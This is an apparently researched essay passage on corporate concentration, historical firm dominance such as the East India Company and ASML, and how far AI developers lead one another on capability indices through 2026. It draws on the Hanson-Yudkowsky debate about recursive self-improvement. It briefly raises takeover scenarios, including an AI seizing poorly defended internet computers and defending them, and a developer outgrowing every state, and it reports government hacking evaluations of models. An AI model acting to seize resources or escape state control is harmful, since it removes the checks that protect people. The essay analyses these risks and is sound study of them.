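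Still, large American firms as a group have greatly increased their share of corporate assets. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the top 0.1% of corporations held 47% of these assets in the early 1930s and 88% by 2018. Many large firms shared in this gain. Studies that look only at the top twenty or so tend to find weaker trends, and the two largest companies in the world now differ in revenue by about half a percent. Sandberg expected a range of strong players to be fairly stable, and feared a single player jumping ahead. The economy as a whole looks more like a range of strong players, though particular industries can look as if one player has jumped ahead.

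### Productivity

Companies vary far less in *productivity*, the output a firm gets from a given amount of input, than in size. Amazon sells more than a self-employed trader mostly because it has more people, warehouses and computers, not because it is twelve million times better at selling things.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024) compares American factories with others in the same industry. In the average industry in 2021, a factory at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th percentile, up from about 2.3 times in 1987. Part of that difference comes from some factories having more machinery. For *total factor productivity*, which measures output against all inputs combined, including machinery, the ratio was about 1.7 in 2021 and 1.6 in 1987.

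Wider comparisons give larger ratios, but these are still small compared with the differences in size. *Dispersion in Dispersion*, the paper behind the official figures, cites the economist Chad Syverson's finding that factories at the 90th percentile were about four times as productive per worker as those at the 10th. In his 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?*, Syverson put the same ratio at about 1.9 for total factor productivity in the United States and cited estimates above 5 for China and India.

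A small difference in productivity can represent a long lead. If productivity grows by 2% a year, a factory that is 2.6 times as productive as another is about 48 years ahead of it.

Some evidence suggests that the best firms are pulling away from the rest. *The Best versus the Rest*, a 2016 paper from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by 2.8% a year among the leading manufacturers and by 0.6% among the rest, which widened the ratio between them by about 30%. But the paper reselected the top 5% each year, so the figures don't track a fixed set of firms. Gaps can also narrow, as in American drinks manufacturing, where the ratio between the 75th and 25th percentiles of total factor productivity fell from about 3.3 in 2000 to 1.8 in 2021.

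### Profit and market share

Amazon and Walmart have almost the same revenue, but Amazon is much more profitable. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has about the same revenue as China National Petroleum, but Fortune ranks Alphabet as the most profitable company in the world. Alphabet made $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion, or about 33 cents per dollar. Profit is also more concentrated than revenue among the 500 largest companies, where the top 50 have 33% of the revenue and 39% of the profit.

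Economists disagree about where such profits come from. David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that markets increasingly reward *superstar firms*. When customers can easily compare sellers, a firm that is slightly better or cheaper can win a much larger share of the market. In their view, concentration can result from strong competition. The same year, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that American firms charged on average 21% more than the cost of making one extra unit in 1980, and 61% more in 2016, a rise that looks like growing market power. James Traina objected that they had left out most of the cost of marketing and management, and found a much smaller rise when he included it.

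In the century of data collected by Kwon and colleagues, concentration rose but profit as a share of sales showed no long-run trend. It collapsed in the Great Depression, recovered in the 1940s, drifted down until the 1980s and then rose slightly. This makes it harder to believe that market power simply grew. Kwon and colleagues point out that concentration can go with either more or less competition, and that they cannot tell from their data which occurred. National figures can also be a poor guide to how much choice customers have. If a supermarket chain opens a branch in a town with a single grocer, the national market becomes more concentrated, but the town now has two sellers.

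### How a company keeps its lead, and how it loses it

A large firm can spread the cost of a design, a factory or an advertising campaign over more customers. This advantage is greatest in software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing. But cheap copying alone doesn't produce a dominant firm. ITIF's *Inequality Has Been the Price of Winning in Big Tech; That's Changing*, a 2022 essay from an American think tank, points out that films and books also cost almost nothing to copy, yet the media industry remains more fragmented, because people may read a thousand books but typically use one search engine.

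*Network effects* help explain why users settle on a few services. A social network is more useful when your friends are on it, so a new one can struggle to attract users even if its software is better. A firm may also keep its best tools to itself. The economist James Bessen found that industries whose firms build more of their own software tend to be more concentrated. Other firms control something scarce, such as a mine, a patent or the output of the only good supplier.

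Companies can also buy the rivals that threaten them. Cabral (2016), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets*, distinguishes leading in technology from leading in the market. Intel dominated the processor market even when its smaller rival AMD made faster processors. In Cabral's model, a small firm can take the lead in technology with a modest improvement or take over the market with a drastic one. Under the conditions he studies, letting the dominant firm buy its rival's technology leads small firms to make more modest improvements, because they can sell them, and fewer drastic ones, because selling a modest improvement already pays well. This protects the dominant firm's position.

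Dominant firms still lose their leads. Rivals imitate products, and employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, for example, left the chipmaker Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. Governments sometimes break companies up, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911. A new product can also make the old market less important. Cabral lists IBM as dominant in the 1980s, Microsoft in the 1990s, and then Google and Facebook. A leader has less reason than its rivals to create such a product, because the product would mostly replace the leader's own sales.

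Newcomers may be displacing established firms less often than they used to. Start-ups have driven much of American growth, but a rising share of the workforce has ended up in older companies, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics Trace Evolution of Job Growth, Employment at U.S. Firms* (2022). Technology companies on Fortune's list increased their combined profits by 36% in 2025, to about $835 billion, which so far doesn't support the ITIF essay's argument that the power of the largest technology companies had peaked during the pandemic.

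### How ASML overtook Nikon

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. In the 1980s, the Japanese camera maker Nikon overtook the American firms that had led the business. ASML began in the Netherlands in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and a smaller company, ASM International. Nikon had better technology and more money than ASML, and it had most of the important customers.

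Nikon made its own lenses and many other components, while ASML bought lenses from the German firm Zeiss and concentrated on combining other companies' parts into a working machine. This made ASML dependent on suppliers, but it could use the best work of several specialists without mastering all their trades. In 2001 it introduced a machine with two tables, which saved time by measuring one silicon wafer while printing another. By about 2002 it had passed Nikon in sales.

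Both firms then had to decide how to print finer lines. The industry had planned to move from light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to 157, but suitable lenses were very hard to make. Burn-Jeng Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, proposed keeping the existing light and putting water between the lens and the wafer. Water shortens the wavelength by a factor of about 1.44, to 134 nanometres, which is shorter than that of the planned replacement. ASML took up the idea quickly, while Nikon was slower to bring a machine to market.

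The next step, to extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, was much larger. The machines use mirrors and work in a vacuum, because air absorbs the light. American national laboratories and a group of companies led by Intel did much of the early research. The American government accepted ASML as a partner but kept Nikon out. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of ASML between them and to help pay for its research. Nikon built a prototype and later gave up. Chipmakers began using ASML's machines for mass production around 2019, and no other company sells extreme ultraviolet machines.

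Nikon had more experience and more money than ASML, a newcomer, but lost to it within twenty years. Nikon's early lead didn't protect it when the best way to make the product changed, and two of ASML's main advantages, its suppliers and its customers' money, came from outside the company. ASML's present lead looks harder to match, since a rival would need to recreate the network of suppliers as well as the machine. Nikon sells no extreme ultraviolet machines, so the ratio of ASML's sales of them to Nikon's is infinite. Yet Nikon remains independent of ASML and still makes cameras and older kinds of lithography machine.

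### Why the largest companies don't rule the others

The most important restraint on companies is that states hold superior force. The American government collects about $5 trillion a year, roughly seven times Amazon's revenue, but even the many governments that collect less than Amazon could send police to close one of its warehouses. Amazon has no army to stop them, and no major state would let it raise one.

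Comparisons between companies and countries often exaggerate the size of companies by setting their revenue against countries' output. According to Fortune, the companies on its global list have revenue worth more than a third of world output. But revenue counts the same steel twice, once when a steelmaker sells it and again when a carmaker sells it as part of a car, while a country's output counts only the value that each firm adds. Even a comparison that corrected for this would measure wealth rather than the ability to use force.

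Courts let small firms use the state's power against large ones. Nikon sued ASML and Zeiss over patents, and in 2019 they agreed to pay Nikon €150 million, although ASML had long since overtaken it. A shopkeeper who owns her building can refuse to sell it to Amazon, however rich Amazon is. This protection is weaker when the large firm can outspend its opponent on lawyers or persuade politicians to change the law. A company can also try to get a state to use force on its behalf. United Fruit, an American banana company, lobbied the US government against land reform in Guatemala before the CIA helped overthrow the country's government in 1954, though historians disagree about how much the lobbying mattered.

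Large companies need other people, too. ASML would have nothing to sell without Zeiss, and it would have few buyers if it drove the leading chipmakers out of business. But dependence can be very unequal. A merchant who sells mostly through Amazon's website may have no realistic way to refuse its terms. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging among other things that it punished sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. Amazon denies breaking the law. If the allegation is true, some companies are already partly in another's power, and their best hope of escape is a stronger third party.

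Shared ownership is a weaker restraint. Large investment funds hold shares in most big public companies, so a fund gains little if one of its airlines ruins another. But it may also prefer that they compete less, at their customers' expense. In 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common ownership raised fares on the average American air route by 3% to 7%, a finding that other economists dispute. Shared ownership also does not protect a corner shop that has no outside shareholders.

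### The East India Company

The East India Company acquired an army and came to rule tens of millions of people. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1686, hoping for better trading terms, the Company went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India and was far stronger. The emperor Aurangzeb's forces seized Company trading posts and besieged Bombay, and the Company had to beg his pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again.

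Seventy years later, the Company had improved its army, but the empire had changed more. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, his successors lost control of the provinces, and in 1739 a Persian army sacked Delhi. In 1757, the Company's commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000. He had secretly arranged for one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, to hold his troops back in return for the throne. In 1765, after the Company had won another victory, the emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. By the early 1800s, the Company had an army of around 200,000 men.

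The usual restraints on a company had failed in Bengal. No remaining state there could defeat the Company, and it gradually took over the courts that might have heard complaints against it. It had once needed to ship silver from Europe to pay for Bengal's cloth, but now it could buy the cloth with Bengal's own taxes. Its agents forced weavers to sell to them at low prices, and its royal charter barred other English merchants from offering more. Its shareholders lived thousands of miles away and owned no part of the businesses it was ruining. The Company kept demanding taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed a large part of the population.

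The same company ruled Bengal for a century, but it never had authority over people in Britain, where it remained subject to the state. It ran short of money in 1772 and had to ask the government for a loan, and Parliament used the occasion to start regulating it. A government board took charge of its political decisions in 1784. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and on trade with China in 1833, and the British state took over its army and territories after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

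The two places differed in whether someone stronger than the Company could restrain it. The Company's advantage over Bengal in 1757 was much smaller than Amazon's over a corner shop, and Bengal's ruler had more soldiers and far more subjects. The shop stays independent despite Amazon's enormous advantage because a state stronger than both of them enforces the rules. A developer that outgrew its own government would have removed that protection, so the shop's survival today is no evidence of how others would fare then. The Company's history is a closer guide, but even the Company answered to Parliament in the end, and no company has yet outgrown every state that could restrain it.

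## Why one developer gets far ahead, and the gap in AI now

A company would have to get far ahead of other companies before it could outgrow every state. In a November 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson asked what determines the size of the best competitor's lead. He imagined several firms making the next generation of a product such as a lawnmower or a mobile phone, and asked how much better the best product would be, relative to its cost, than the second best or the average. He listed fifteen factors, and advised anyone who feared domination by a single competitor to promote those that keep the firms' results close together.

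### What widens the gap and what narrows it

Firms with unequal resources tend to make unequal products. The inequality grows if winning one round helps a firm win the next, which Hanson called *cumulative advantage*. A firm can also pull ahead by being the first to seize something valuable, such as the only good site for a dam, if taking and defending it costs much less than it is worth. Luck also spreads competitors out over time. If it affects each month's progress independently, a contest that lasts four times as long will leave the firms about twice as far apart. Laws that keep competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs can also widen the gap.

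Hanson also expected quality to vary more when it depends on a few crucial choices, a situation he called *lumpy design*. If a product's quality depends on a single choice worth 100 points, and half of all firms get it right, half will score 100 and the other half 0. If quality depends instead on a hundred separate choices worth one point each, about 19 firms in 20 will score between 40 and 60.

Leaks narrow the gap because competitors copy the best design. Shared standards make leaks more useful, since engineers can more easily understand a rival's work when it is built like their own. When firms buy inputs from one another, some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. Antitrust law can stop a few firms from winning too much. If each firm can find its own niche, all of them may survive. Firms that own large shares in each other mind less if another wins. Hanson noted that this lets them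 tolerate a wider gap, but also gives them reason to share information, which narrows it.

More competitors can shrink the leader's margin over the second-best firm while widening its margin over the average firm. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of three firms will on average beat both the second best and the average by about 0.85 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). With ten firms, the best will beat the second best by about 0.54 and the average by about 1.54. The effect of a lead in quality also depends on customers, who may desert a slightly worse product or hardly notice the difference. Strong network effects can outweigh quality altogether.

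Hanson believed that information leaks had become more important over time. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry left competitors much less unequal, which he thought was mainly because information leaked more easily. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Google's method of ranking web pages had not leaked. Another replied that Google had described the main idea in a patent and kept only the details secret. Whether such a leak lets others catch up depends on how much of the lead comes from the secret details.

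### Yudkowsky's additions

Yudkowsky agreed with all the factors and suggested more. One was *structure variance*. Competitors whose designs differ more will get more varied results and may gain less from shared standards. Another was *exclusivity*. Several firms can use the same good design unless patents prevent it, but an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs.

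The addition that mattered most to the debate was *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its own design. Unlike a lawnmower company, an AI developer can use its product to write software for the next version. Yudkowsky thought that recursivity, structure variance and cumulative advantage from self-improvement explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

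Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he had already given a different explanation for Engelbart's failure. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, which a team working alone doesn't have. In effect, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a developer's own AI could replace that community.

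### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

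The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model was overtaking another. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a combined 194 days, from September 2024 to March 2025. Based on the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in July 2026, an OpenAI model also led from mid-April 2025 to the end of June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. In the May edition of the scores, Google led for two more weeks. OpenAI therefore led for far longer than any one of its models did. Globaia, which charts a later edition of the index, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one laboratory to another.

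Some of these changes are too small to mean much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and by July GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, 161.3 to 161.0. Each score's uncertainty range runs from about 3 points below it to 8 or 9 points above.

Larger differences between developers are easier to interpret. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap is about six months of progress. The table applies that rate to each developer's best score at the end of June 2026.

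| Developer | Best model with a score | Score | Months behind the top, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
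| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

September 2024 is also when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models that don't do this, the top score had risen by only 6 points a year. This looks like a case of lumpy design, since one idea more than doubled the pace. That idea kept OpenAI at the top for 194 days, until Google released a strong reasoning model of its own. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was faster than Google, and by January 2025 it was offering a rival to OpenAI's o1 that anyone could download.

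### How far behind the open models are

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, while other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. The time these *open* models take to match the best *closed* ones roughly measures how long only a few developers have a new capability.

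Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. An earlier analysis had found a three-month lag for the period from 2023 to October 2025. The newer estimate uses a lenient test, in which an open model has caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. Open models were also 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

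The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI did not claim that open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

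Later results don't show the gap narrowing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, puts open models six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In September, open models were about seven months behind on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Comparisons between countries give similar figures. Every model that has topped the index since 2023 is American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind.

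In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to overturn these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 among text models while costing 40% less. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's own 35 published tests, but it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

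Kimi K3 did much worse in government tests of hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The institutes also gave it 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never used one to run code of its choice, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases. A model can therefore be close to the leaders in popular uses but well behind them in hacking, which matters for power.

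### What public scores miss

Developers can tune their models to do well on famous tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do this more. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their makers have not seen. This is one reason Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too low.

The other reason is that closed developers do not always release their best models. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could find flaws in software by itself. Selected partners had already been using it to find and fix bugs, while the public had to wait. Epoch AI's July table lists an early version of the model but gives it no score. The partners' use may have contributed to a rise in publicly disclosed flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large software makers and similar organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in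 June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other AI models probably found some of them, so nobody can say how much of the increase was due to Mythos.

Customers may also get a restricted version of a model. The American models in the Kimi K3 comparison ran with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. A developer's staff can therefore have a stronger hacking tool than its customers, even when both use the same underlying model. For outsiders, these restrictions can shrink the gap or even reverse it. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal might get more help from a weaker model like this than from a better one that refuses.

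Private use of new models in research could hide the most important lead. Suppose one developer uses each new model to speed up its own work for three months before selling it, while an open competitor releases its models immediately. If the first developer's model goes on sale four months before the competitor releases an equally capable one, its real lead is seven months. If both developers wait three months, the gap between their releases matches the real gap. Public scores would not reveal a change in these delays. If one developer began waiting a year, its rivals would seem to be catching up even while its real lead was growing.

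### How knowledge leaks, and what secrecy could stop

Published research spreads ideas to everyone at once. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, and OpenAI built GPT-4 on it. A company can prevent this by not publishing, and the leading developers now keep many of their methods secret. But selling a product still reveals that its method works. Once OpenAI had sold a reasoning model, other developers knew that the approach was worth pursuing.

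Hanson counted the movement of staff between companies as another way of sharing information, but a reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that key employees also take skill and experience, which a stolen document would not supply. Anthropic's founders, for instance, came from OpenAI. This way of losing knowledge to competitors may be the hardest to prevent. A company can divide its secrets among its staff or pay people to stay, but California, where many AI laboratories are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

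Open weights give followers a working model as well as an idea. The leader can keep its own weights private, but it can't stop a follower from publishing theirs. AISI points out that such a release is permanent, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching. Each open release therefore sets a minimum level of capability that every other developer can start from, however secretive the leader becomes.

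Developers can also learn from a rival's product through *distillation*, which means training their own model on the rival model's answers to a large number of questions. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking. This could happen if a public model refuses to answer dangerous questions, because a model trained on its answers would then learn little about them. In that case, restrictions on use would slow copying as well as misuse.

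A leader can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or showing less of a model's reasoning. It can end distillation of a model by not selling access to it, but then it also gives up the income. UberTool, the imaginary company in Hanson's essay, planned something similar, keeping its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Today's leading AI developers instead mostly sell access to strong models within months of making them, and use the money to pay for computing power.

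### Computing power and money

Hanson's first factor, unequal resources, is much stronger in AI than the short leads suggest. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, and DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro. Epoch labels the first two estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, Grok 4 took about 50 times as much computing to train as V4-Pro, and GPT-5 took about 7 times as much.

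The extra computing gave a surprisingly short lead. DeepSeek released V4-Pro about nine months after Grok 4 and eight and a half months after GPT-5. It scored higher than Grok 4, with 149.7 points to 147.1, and came within a point of GPT-5. xAI, which had the largest of these training runs, finished last in the table of developers. A follower can evidently make up for much of its disadvantage in computing with better methods, some of which it may have learned from the leaders.

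Training runs only partly show who controls computing power. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These suppliers gain when their customers succeed, as Hanson's interdependence factor implies. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, although Google competes with it. These ties spread the gains among a few very large companies but do little for a developer outside the group.

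Chips are exclusive in Yudkowsky's sense, because two developers can use the same training method but not the same chip at the same time. A company that buys up scarce chips and electricity can keep a rival from using them even if the rival knows all its methods. American export controls, an example of Hanson's legal barriers, also keep many of the best chips from Chinese developers.

Revenue is even more unequal. In August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, which is its current subscription and usage income scaled up to a full year, above $65 billion. Moonshot's was about $300 million in June, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV. Anthropic's figure is more than 200 times as large. But Cloutier and colleagues thought that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

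Several things could explain so large a ratio. Customers may pay much more for a slightly better model, since one mistake in a long program can cost more than the model does. Some may not want a Chinese supplier. Moonshot's revenue also understates how widely people use its models, because anyone can run an open model on their own computers, and Moonshot earns nothing from much of this use.

Followers can also be cheaper, which matters because Hanson's question was about quality relative to cost. AISI compared what it cost to solve hacking tasks that both models in a pair could always solve. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. A customer who needs only that level of ability would get about 45 times as much work per dollar from the follower. The leader's advantage is in tasks that only its newest models can do.

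By these measurements, leads in released models are short, usually less than a year even over developers with far less money, and different models and laboratories have held first place. Computing power and revenue are much more concentrated, and a few companies have most of what a developer would need to build a longer lead. So far, copying and the sale of strong models have kept that concentration from producing such a lead. A leader that stopped selling its best models would lose income, but it would keep its chips, and its rivals would have less to copy.

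## Leads in intelligence amplification

A leading developer that stopped selling its best models would be betting that they were worth more as tools for building the next ones. The bet succeeds only if better thinking tools lead quickly to much better ones. Suppose writing code takes half the time needed to build a new version and running experiments takes the other half. Doubling the speed of coding would cut the total time to 75% of what it was, and making coding ten times as fast would cut it to 55%. No coding tool could cut it below 50%, because the experiments would take as long as before.

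The next improvement may also be harder to find, since people tend to make the easy ones first. The loop can sustain itself only if each improvement speeds up the slow parts of the work enough to outweigh this growing difficulty. Those slow parts might be running experiments, waiting for new chips, raising money, or getting know-how that belongs to somebody else.

### UberTool and Engelbart

In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist approached by UberTool Corp. The company wants millions of dollars to improve its tools jointly in a rapid burst, after which it expects to dominate most industries. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success could justify the investment, so Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that there was even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replies that the innovation should look much larger than farming.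 He would also distrust UberTool if it talked about return on investment, because its founders wouldn't be acting as if they believed their own plan.

Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone else he knew of to trying it. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. In the early 1970s, Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. The tools hadn't made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

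Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software, because he would still have lacked a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should succeed where UberTool would fail. Engelbart's case shows that being right early about the main ideas is not enough, but his team ran out of money, so we can't infer from this one case what a richer team would have achieved.

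### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive". He compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split *k* more atoms on average. If *k* is 0.5, 100 splits cause 50 more, then 25, and the reaction dies out after about 200 in total. If *k* is slightly above 1, the reaction grows for as long as the fuel lasts.

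Engelbart had praised the ease of cutting and pasting text on a computer. Suppose he expected this to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a word processor can't do. The same applies to inventing new software. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A compiler that improves other programs might make itself 50% faster, but running it on itself again would bring no further gain, because it would be no better at finding improvements.

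A small team also relies on other people for most of the advances it uses. If it produces only 1% of them, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. If the outside world has a thousand times as many people, a team whose productivity rises by 50%, then 10%, then 1% ends up about two-thirds more productive, which is far too little to make up for the difference in numbers. Engelbart would have needed a chipmaker and an electricity company, and he couldn't have used his tools to improve what he bought from them.

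This is close to Hanson's own explanation of what happened in Engelbart's case. But Yudkowsky thought that a tool that was itself a mind could take over more and more of the work the outside world had been doing.

### One person or a whole research community

Dan Clemmensen and Sandberg had argued about this on the Extropians list in May 1998. Clemmensen expected a "spike", in which one person, or at most a few, would use a computer to become more intelligent and then use that intelligence to find the next improvement. The transition would take days or weeks and end with a single superintelligence. Odds quoted in a message that Sandberg answered, apparently Clemmensen's, listed a single human as the likely starting point and a laboratory workgroup or even a mailing list as possible ones. Sandberg preferred a "swell", in which a large part of the research community, or all of society, would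 produce many superintelligences over perhaps a decade.

Clemmensen and Sandberg agreed that Clemmensen's scenario depends on amplification raising general intelligence, so that a person who had solved a problem in interface design could go straight on to one in computer networks. Sandberg expected most methods to strengthen particular skills instead. Someone held up by a hardware problem might then have to learn nanotechnology to get round it, and could save time by giving the new tool to a team of trained nanotechnologists. But he also thought a tool that had adapted itself to one user over years might be of little use to anyone else until they had adapted to it.

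The historical evidence favoured the swell, because movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified intelligence without causing a spike. Clemmensen's side answered that a spike can happen only once, so its absence from history proves little. That is fair, but it leaves the spike without a precedent. Language models have since weakened Sandberg's argument about skills, because one model can write software, explain chip design and summarise biology papers. But no one person built these models. Their leading developers employ thousands of people and depend on decades of published research.

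Laboratories that share their results can also sustain a loop of improvement that would die out in any one of them. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.2 further improvements in every laboratory that learns of it. Then k, the total number of further improvements each one leads to, is 0.2 for a laboratory working in secret and 1.2 for six laboratories that share everything. Progress sustains itself only in the group, because k is above 1. A leading laboratory would therefore slow its own progress by leaving, although it might still leave if that slowed the others more.

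Philip Witham thought the market would keep a leader from withdrawing. Replying to Sandberg's example of the two neighbours, he pointed out that most of the world's computing power in 1998 was in cheap machines. By the same reasoning as in the example, whoever had the most computing power should have earned the most money from it, bought still more, and ended up owning nearly all of it. But sales pay for design, and billions of people buying cheap improvements have more money between them than any one rich user. If a billion people each spend $100 a year and a tenth of that goes into research, the research budget is $10 billion a year, which a lone genius would have to find somewhere else.

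The later history of AI partly supports Witham. In 2012, researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the present boom, on two graphics cards made for video games. Millions of players had in effect paid to develop the hardware. But a mass market doesn't guarantee that everybody gets the best version. A company can sell last year's model to a billion people and spend the proceeds on a better one that it keeps for itself, so Witham's buyers can finance a leader's private advantage as well as erode it. The company can also raise money from investors before it has much to sell, as AI developers have done.

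### Embryos and implants

The biological routes are slower. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated what parents could gain by choosing among embryos created through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). They put the standard deviation in genetic potential for intelligence among embryos from the same parents at 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would add about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of a hundred would add about 19, so having ten times as many embryos would less than double the gain.

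Those figures assume that scientists can tell which embryo is best. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated that the genetic scores then available would add only about 2.5 points. A 2022 study of schooling in about three million people found that such scores predict much less well between siblings, which is the comparison parents choosing an embryo must make. This is because the scores partly reflect the family environment. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was advertising a gain of more than six points from a choice of ten embryos. Few, if any, of the children needed to test the company's claim had been born.

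If a country adopted embryo selection tomorrow and it worked as well as Shulman and Bostrom hoped, the first children would start work as researchers in about 25 years. Only then could they begin to improve the method. A rival that copied the programme five years later would be a fifth of that 25-year cycle behind, whereas a software team that releases a better tool every three months goes through twenty cycles in that time. Embryo selection would also be easy to copy, since many countries have IVF clinics and much of the genetic research is public.

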